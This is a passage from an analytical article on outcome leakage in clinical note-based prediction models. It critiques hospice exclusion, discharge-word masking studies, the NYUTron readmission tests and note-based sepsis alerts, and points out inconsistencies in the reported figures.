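Developers can also keep the notes intact and remove the cases whose notes reveal the outcome. When a model predicts death after discharge, the obvious cases to remove are patients discharged to a hospice, because everyone involved expects them to die soon. These patients are easy to find because the structured record lists where each patient went.

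Whether the exclusion is legitimate depends on when the model makes its prediction. Albu and colleagues advise developers never to include or exclude patients based on anything that happens after the prediction, and give excluding patients who died as an example of what to avoid. Staff already know at discharge who has died in hospital and who is going to a hospice, so a model can exclude both groups if it runs then, but not if it runs on the second day of the stay.

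van Aken and colleagues seem to have broken this rule in their task on length of stay. Their four categories of stay add up to 43,609 admissions, exactly the number that ended in survival, so they apparently left out everyone who died. A hospital could not do the same when a patient arrives.

In the earlier hypothetical example, the word "hospice" appears in the notes of 48 of 1,000 patients and raises the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.68. Suppose 36 of the 48 went to a hospice, and 24 of those 36 died. Excluding those 36 patients leaves 964 patients and 96 deaths. The word now appears in the notes of only 12 patients, half of whom die. If the model without the word still has an AUROC of 0.59, adding the word raises it only to 0.61.

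The word still helps a little because the destination field misses some patients who have chosen hospice care. If they go home with a visiting hospice service or to a nursing home, the field lists the home or the facility. Other patients' notes record a hospice discussion that did not lead to a referral. A developer could exclude everyone whose notes mention hospice or comfort care, but this would also remove people who had refused it, for whom a forecast might be useful.

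With this exclusion, the model predicts death only among patients whom the hospital did not send to a hospice, so its developers can't claim that it works for all discharged patients. The narrower group is the right one for a tool meant to prompt conversations about end-of-life care.

Developers can keep these patients in the data by changing the outcome, for example by counting palliative care as well as death, as Albu and colleagues suggest. The developers then also have to remove everything staff recorded after the event. Even so, the leak may only move earlier in the stay. If the invented patient's event is the comfort care order at hour 80, the note from hour 70 about meeting the family becomes a strong clue to it.

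Palliative care teams also treat pain in people who may live for years, and the wider label would count that contact as an event. A predicted risk of 30% would no longer mean a 30% chance of dying, and it would depend on how readily the hospital calls the team. The developers would have to report how many events were deaths and how many were referrals.

Martin-Loeches and Cai suggest predicting outcomes that staff cannot bring about by writing or deciding something, such as a sustained fall in blood pressure or a rise in lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues lack oxygen. If the outcome includes a treatment, such as starting a ventilator, they want a physiological criterion alongside it and results reported separately for the two types of event. This suits early warning, which predicts whether a patient will get worse in the next 6 to 12 hours, but it doesn't help someone who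 needs to forecast deaths.

### Masking discharge words

Masking is meant to remove only the words that reveal the outcome. A team at the University of California, Irvine, tested it in two 2026 papers, *Building Safe and Deployable Clinical Natural Language Processing under Temporal Leakage Constraints* (February) and *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction* (November). The models in both papers predict whether a patient will go home the day after planned spine surgery, as 22% of patients did in the November paper's data. The February paper reports a cohort of 1,251 patients, but its training, validation and test sets total 1,956, the number in the November paper, so 1,251 appears to be the size of the training set alone.

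Filtering notes by time had not removed the surgeons' plans. According to the November paper, notes from the day of surgery often contain phrases such as "likely home POD1" (POD1 is the first day after the operation). The team dealt with these phrases in three steps.

1. They fine-tuned BioClinicalBERT, an encoder trained on clinical text, on the unmasked notes. This model was only a probe for finding suspect words.
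2. They flagged words in the training notes that had very high SHAP values (the top 1% in the February paper) and were also on the team's list of discharge terms, which included "home" and "tomorrow".
3. They replaced the flagged words in the training notes with a blank token and trained the same type of model again.

In its example, the team removes "tomorrow" from "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled". A reader can still tell that the patient will probably leave soon, and the team acknowledges that a language model may infer a missing word from its context.

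The November paper reports these results for the encoder before and after masking.

| Measure | Unmasked | Masked |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | 0.52 | 0.49 |
| Precision | 0.61 | 0.66 |
| Recall | 0.68 | 0.57 |
| Brier score | 0.093 | 0.071 |

The February paper lists a test set of 392 patients, 88 of whom went home the next day. If the November results come from the same set, the unmasked model identified 60 of the 88 and wrongly flagged 38 other patients, while the masked model identified 50 and wrongly flagged 26. Masking would then have prevented 12 false alarms but made the model miss 10 more discharges.

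The team concludes that the masked model is better calibrated. The lower Brier score supports this, since the model's ranking of patients became slightly worse and the improvement must therefore have come from the probabilities themselves. But that doesn't show that the removal of leaked words caused the improvement. Adjusting a model's probabilities can have a similar effect without removing any text. In the February paper, a standard adjustment lowered the Brier score of a logistic regression from 0.19 to 0.14 and that of LightGBM, a model built from decision trees, from 0.09 to 0.08. (The team fitted and scored this adjustment on the same patients, so the gains may be slightly too large.)

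The blank token is another possible explanation. The November team masked the training notes but not the test notes. The blanks replaced discharge words, which were probably more common in the notes of patients about to leave, so the model could have learned to treat a blank as a sign of discharge. Without blanks in the test notes, such a model would give lower probabilities and flag fewer patients, as the masked model did. Running the masked model on masked test notes would show whether this happened. Masking random words, a control the team did not include, would show whether the choice of words mattered.

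### A change in the data behind the February results

The February paper combines the notes with structured data and reports a much larger effect. The table shows its validation set results before and after masking.

| Model | AUROC, before | AUROC, after | Recall, before | Recall, after | Brier, before | Brier, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.78 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
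| Random forest | 0.90 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| XGBoost | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| LightGBM | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.82 | 0.00 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

After masking, three of the four models identified no next-day discharges at the usual threshold of 0.5. The team says this is because masking made the models extremely cautious, and suggests a different threshold. It also takes the lower Brier scores as a sign of better probability estimates.

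The published figures suggest instead that the two sets of results describe different data. Before masking, the paper's counts for LightGBM include 70 next-day discharges among 313 patients, or 22%. After masking, three models predicted that every patient would stay, so their precision equals the share of patients who did stay. The paper reports this precision as 0.96, which means only about 4% went home the next day. With the original 313 patients, the precision would have been 0.78.

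The logistic regression results suggest the same. A precision of 0.69 requires at least 9 correct flags out of 13. If 9 correct flags amount to a recall of 0.09, at least 95 patients went home the next day, but the validation set had only 70. If those 95 were about 4% of the data, the results cover more than 2,000 cases, more than the whole study contains. Perhaps the program counted individual notes instead of patients in the second analysis, but this is a guess.

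The change means the Brier scores can't be compared directly. An uninformative model that gives every patient the average risk $p$ scores $p(1-p)$, which is 0.17 when 22% of patients go home and 0.04 when 4% do. LightGBM's score was about half the uninformative model's both before and after masking, so there is no sign that its probabilities improved. The random forest got worse relative to the uninformative model, going from a little over half its score to about three quarters. These ratios are rough because the paper rounds the scores to two decimal places.

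The same change could explain why the models stopped flagging anyone. When only 4% of patients have an outcome, a model may never give anyone a probability above 0.5, even without masking. Masking also seems unlikely to have raised the AUROC of logistic regression from 0.78 to 0.93, since it only removes information.

Even with the same patients, the February comparison would have been between partly masked notes and notes masked further. The team had already used fixed rules to blank out "discharge", "dc", "overnight" and similar words, as well as "tomorrow" where it referred to going home, before training the models in the "before" results. The second round of masking could remove only what those rules had missed. The February paper therefore provides no usable evidence on whether masking improves calibration or makes models too cautious.

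The November paper shows signs of a similar problem. It reports a precision of 0.69, a recall of 0.62 and a Brier score of 0.042 for LightGBM trained on structured data alone. If 22% of the patients went home the next day, this model misclassified about 15% of them. At a threshold of 0.5, each misclassification has a squared error of at least 0.25, so together they add at least 0.037 to the Brier score. To score 0.042 overall, the model would have to predict probabilities very close to 0.5 for every patient it misclassified and very close to 0 or 1 for every patient it classified correctly. A lower share of discharges or a different threshold would explain the figures more easily. This doesn't directly undermine the encoder's results, but it is a reason to check that all the scores in the table come from the same patients.

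### Choosing notes by the discharge date

Masking also does not fix the flaw, described earlier, in how both papers select notes. Only patients who stayed longer can have notes from later days, so a mention of the third day after surgery would still reveal a long stay.

It is uncertain how much this affected the scores. The November paper also describes its input as notes from the day of surgery only, and if the team applied that limit to every patient, there was no leak. The encoder takes only the first 512 tokens, so the later notes may have been cut off. A logistic regression on the words in the notes, which could easily have used a word such as "POD3", had an AUROC of only 0.77. These points suggest that the leak was small or absent, but using the same cut-off for every patient, such as 20:00 on the day of surgery, would have ruled it out.

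The structured data need the same check. On their own, they predicted next-day discharge with an AUROC of 0.95, better than the notes with or without masking, and procedure codes were among the most influential inputs. Albu and colleagues warn that hospitals generally use these codes for billing and may enter them only at the end of a stay. The planned operation is known in advance, but if the codes included procedures from later days, they would reveal which patients had stayed.

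It is also doubtful that masking these words is right for this task. The February paper presents discharge forecasts as a help in managing beds and staffing, and for that "likely home POD1" is useful evidence, as long as the surgeon wrote it before the forecast. If the aim were to find patients who could go home sooner than their surgeons expect, the phrase would be of no use, and losing 10 of 60 correctly predicted discharges might be acceptable.

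## Tests on later, outside and live notes

Removing leaked text from a study's notes does not show how well a model will work in a hospital. Developers can test the model on later notes from the same hospital, on another hospital's notes, or on live notes. In a live test, the model makes each prediction from whatever notes staff have filed by that moment. Live tests usually start silently, with the predictions hidden from staff.

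Tests on later and outside notes normally use finished records, so they miss some leaks. For example, a model may learn that "expired" in a discharge summary means death. Doctors use the same word in other years and at other hospitals, so the model still scores well on both tests. Only live notes lack the word, because a patient who is still in the ICU has no discharge summary. A model's reliance on a comfort care order is harder to detect, because live notes also contain the order if staff filed it before the forecast.

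| What the model relies on | Later period | Another hospital | Live use |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Expired" in a discharge summary | Still there | Still there | Missing |
| A sentence added after the forecast but stored under an earlier time | Still there | Still there | Missing |
| "Comfort measures only", filed before the forecast | Still there | Still there | Still there |
| One ward's stock phrase | Gone if the template has changed | Probably gone | Gone if the template has changed |

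In the earlier calculation, one phrase raised a model's AUROC from 0.80 to 0.895. If staff wrote that phrase only after the time of the forecast, the model could still score 0.895 on both later and outside records, but it would score about 0.80 on live notes, which would not yet contain the phrase. The live score could be even lower, because a model that learned to rely on the phrase may give too little weight to signs of illness.

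A fall in the score doesn't prove that a model used a leak or a shortcut. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* lists other, more ordinary causes. A disease may be more common at the new hospital, the hospital may define the outcome differently, or its laboratory may use another code for the same test. Changes in wording matter too. For example, a filter for statements of death seemed to work on MIMIC-III but failed on MIMIC-IV.

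### ICU notes from three hospitals

Marafino, Park and colleagues (2018) ran the largest cross-hospital test of ICU notes discussed here, in *Validation of Prediction Models for Critical Care Outcomes Using Natural Language Processing*. They predicted death in hospital for 101,196 patients, 10.4% of whom died. The patients came from 20 ICUs at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF), Mills-Peninsula (a community hospital in California) and Beth Israel Deaconess, the Boston hospital behind MIMIC.

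The team used all notes from the first 24 hours in the ICU and kept the 1,000 most common terms at each hospital. It gave more weight to terms that appeared in few patients' notes. To limit the effect of copying and pasting, it used the logarithm of each term's count, so the fifth copy of a sentence added much less than the first.

A logistic regression on pooled data from all three hospitals had an AUROC of 0.831 using only the highest and lowest laboratory values and vital signs. This rose to 0.899 with measures drawn from all the readings, and to 0.922 when the notes were added. The team then trained a model at each hospital and tested it at the other two. The paper's text and table disagree about which hospital supplied the training data for each result, so the table below gives the two results for each pair of hospitals together.

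| Hospitals | AUROC without notes | AUROC with notes |
|---|---|---|
| UCSF and Beth Israel Deaconess | 0.876, 0.888 | 0.897, 0.923 |
| UCSF and Mills-Peninsula | 0.801, 0.823 | 0.878, 0.894 |
| Beth Israel Deaconess and Mills-Peninsula | 0.803, 0.814 | 0.854, 0.857 |

Adding notes improved the AUROC in all six tests, by 0.021 to 0.077. Five of the gains were larger than the 0.023 gain in the pooled data. This is good evidence that the text's value did not come mainly from one hospital's writing habits. Many of the most influential terms, such as "shock", "coagulopathy" (a clotting disorder) and "pupils" (meaning fixed pupils), describe the same illness at any hospital.

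The cross-hospital results are much weaker evidence about leakage, since "CMO" means comfort measures only in both Boston and San Francisco. Leakage was a real risk because 14.7% of the deaths, about 1,540, happened within the first 24 hours, so the observation window for those patients extended to their deaths.

Marafino and colleagues therefore also looked through the lists of terms and found none that seemed to indicate death or planning for it, such as "expired" or "CMO" (comfort measures only). When they repeated the analysis with only the patients alive at 24 hours, the gain from adding notes was similar.

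These checks make it unlikely that outcome phrases had a large effect. They are less able to rule out an effect from care decisions, which can show up in ordinary words such as "family" and "goals" that would not stand out in a list. The second check also keeps a patient whose family chose comfort care at hour 20 and who died at hour 30. The clinical terms are slightly ambiguous too, because fixed pupils and a missing gag reflex are signs of severe brain injury, but doctors also look for both when they test for brain death.

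### A readmission model on live notes

NYUTron is a language model trained on 7.25 million notes from NYU Langone Health, a hospital system in New York. In *Health system-scale language models are all-purpose prediction engines* (2023), Jiang, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it to predict from a discharge note whether a patient would return to hospital within 30 days.

| Test | Dates of the notes | AUROC |
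|---|---|---|
| Random sample | January 2011 to May 2021, as in training | 0.84 |
| Later period | June to December 2021 | 0.80 |
| Live | January to April 2022 | 0.79 |

In the live test, the model made a prediction each time a doctor signed a discharge note. The test covered 29,286 stays, and 3,271 patients returned within 30 days. The model flagged 2,692 of them, a recall of 82%, with a precision of 21%.

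Most of the fall came before the model went live. Missing text can't explain that part, because both retrospective tests used finished notes. Patients and writing habits may have changed by late 2021. NYUTron also had an unfair advantage on the random test, because its general training used unlabelled notes written up to 2020, probably including most of the notes in that test. The encoder that had already processed MIMIC-III's test summaries had the same advantage.

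The small further fall in live use shows that the model did not depend heavily on text added after signing. But because a signed discharge note is already complete, the result gives little evidence of how a model would perform in the middle of a stay, when notes are unfinished. A forecast at signing can also come too late. If a doctor signs the note ten days after a patient leaves, the forecast can't help prevent a return on day six, and the note might even mention that return.

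The AUROC did not show that many of the model's correct predictions were for planned returns. Six doctors reviewed 100 returns that the model had correctly flagged and found that 39 were planned. They judged only 27 of the 100 to be preventable. The model's average predicted probability was 82% for the planned returns, which staff already expected, and 32% for the unplanned ones. Discharge notes presumably often mention an arranged return, such as one for the next round of chemotherapy.

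By a rough calculation, the AUROC for unplanned returns alone could be about 0.71, compared with the observed 0.79 for all returns. This assumes that 39% of all 2,692 flagged returns, or about 1,050, were planned and that the model missed no planned returns, which would make them 32% of all 3,271 returns. It also assumes an AUROC of 0.95 for planned returns, which is a guess. The overall AUROC is the average of the AUROCs for the two groups, weighted by their shares of returns. The live test could not reveal weaker performance on unplanned returns because the live notes mentioned the planned returns too.

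Jiang and colleagues also compared hospitals in Manhattan and Brooklyn within the same system. Models fine-tuned on notes from the test hospital did better than models fine-tuned on notes from the other hospital. Local writing habits could explain this, but so could differences between the patients.

NYUTron's highest score, an AUROC of 0.949 for predicting death in hospital from admission notes, comes from the test on notes from a later period. The live trial did not include this task. A live test would show whether later edits to the admission notes contributed to the score. The score is well above the 0.84 that van Aken and colleagues reported for simulated admission notes, but NYUTron's test covered patients across the whole hospital, many of whom were probably at very low risk.

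### Sepsis alerts before treatment

Sepsis allows a stricter test of timing because doctors who suspect it usually order a lactate test, cultures or antibiotics, and the hospital records the time of each order. The best-known results concern the Epic Sepsis Model, which uses structured data rather than notes. When Kamran and colleagues excluded predictions made after the first sign of treatment, the model's AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.47 and its recall fell from 38% to 20%.

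They also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any doctors' orders. Its AUROC also fell, by 0.09 (from 0.60 to 0.51), so having to predict earlier with less data probably caused much of the Epic model's 0.15 drop. The remaining 0.06 is a rough estimate of how much more the Epic model depended on what doctors had done. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* covers two county emergency departments in 2023, where the same version alerted doctors a median of 0 minutes before the onset of sepsis.

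The second version of Epic's sepsis model did better when Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) evaluated it in live use at four health systems, in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. Its AUROC stayed at 0.80 or higher even before the first relevant order. Among the septic patients it flagged in time, the median warning before that order ranged from 1.4 to 7.1 hours across the systems. But precision was only 13% to 26% at a threshold that caught 60% of cases.

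*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reported more mixed results from a silent live test at Mass General Brigham. The model's AUROC was 0.89 under the sepsis definition used to train it. This fell to 0.75 when the team counted only forecasts made before the first lactate order, but did not fall when they counted only forecasts made before orders for cultures or antibiotics. The second result is less reassuring because the team dated the onset of sepsis to the culture or antibiotics, so cutting off the forecasts at those orders may have removed very little.

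### Whether note-based alerts come before written suspicion

Even the time of the first order may be too late a cut-off for a model that reads notes. Suppose a doctor files a note at 14:20 that says "possible sepsis, will send cultures", and the model raises an alert at 14:30. The doctor orders cultures at 14:40 and antibiotics at 15:10, and the patient meets the sepsis criteria at 17:00. The alert comes two and a half hours before the patient meets the criteria and ten minutes before the first order, but ten minutes after the doctor wrote that they suspected sepsis.

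Goh, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence in sepsis early prediction and diagnosis using unstructured data*, compared a note-based model with doctors at a Singapore hospital. Their model combined topics from the notes with structured data, including cultures and antibiotics. In a test on 1,595 patients from a later period, 87 of whom had sepsis, its AUROC was 0.94 at 12 hours before onset and 0.87 at 48 hours.

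However, the team defined onset as admission to the ICU, and doctors often suspected sepsis long before that. At 48 hours before onset, the model flagged 78% of the septic cases, and doctors had already ordered both a culture and a lactate test in 53%. If both percentages refer to the same cases, the model flagged at least 25% of them before doctors had ordered both tests. This suggests that notes can give an earlier warning than orders, but the doctors may already have mentioned sepsis in those notes.

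The notes helped most 12 to 48 hours before the onset of sepsis, when they raised the AUROC by 0.10 to 0.15. Goh and colleagues attribute this partly to the doctors' judgement in the notes. Their comparison therefore can't show whether the model detects sepsis before doctors do or picks up early concerns the doctors have already recorded.

*Sepsis Prediction at Emergency Department Triage Using Natural Language Processing* comes closer to the question by counting cases flagged before doctors ordered antibiotics, including cases with no such order in the first 12 hours. It also evaluates the models separately for septic patients whom staff had not screened within 30 minutes of triage, the first assessment on arrival. But it treats a blood culture or a set of sepsis orders as the sign of screening, so a patient whose triage note already mentions possible sepsis could still count as unscreened.

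The most relevant live test is of COMPOSER-LLM, which Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues (2025) describe in *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system*. An existing model first calculates the risk of sepsis from structured data. If the risk is high, the system raises an alert without using the notes. If it is borderline, a language model searches the notes for signs of sepsis and of 18 conditions that resemble it. The system raises an alert only if severe sepsis is among the five most likely conditions and the language model found "suspicion of bacterial infection".

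The team ran the system silently in two emergency departments in San Diego. The live results cover six weeks and 754 visits, 139 of them with sepsis.

| Version | Recall, past records | Recall, live | Precision, past records | Precision, live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured data only | 72.9% | 70.8% | 22.6% | 25.1% |
| With notes | 72.1% | 70.8% | 52.9% | 58.2% |

Performance held up in live use even though some notes were unfinished, so the system probably did not depend on text that staff wrote later. However, the precision figures for the version with notes look too high, because the paper counted an alert for a patient without sepsis as false only if severe sepsis ranked first among the possible conditions. The test also left out patients whose risk score never exceeded 0.5, so any septic patients among them were not counted as missed cases.

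The system made forecasts only for patients who had not yet received antibiotics, so its alerts came before treatment. The borderline alerts may still have come after a doctor wrote down a suspicion of infection, because the system looked for such suspicions. Two doctors reviewed 50 false alarms and agreed that in 31 there was a suspicion of bacterial infection at the time. Shashikumar and colleagues take this as a sign that the alerts were useful, but it could equally mean that staff were already considering an infection.

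No study seems to have measured how often note-based sepsis alerts come before a clinician first writes that they suspect sepsis. Researchers would have to find that first mention in each septic patient's notes and exclude every forecast made after the note was filed. There also seems to be no published live test of a model that predicts death from ICU notes or next-day discharge from surgical notes.

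NYUTron and COMPOSER-LLM have been tested live only in the health systems that developed them, and the forecasts did not guide care in either trial. Such trials can't show how staff would change their notes once a model's output mattered to them. Marafino and colleagues warn that some clinicians might word their notes to make patients appear more likely to die, which would make a hospital's risk-adjusted results look better.
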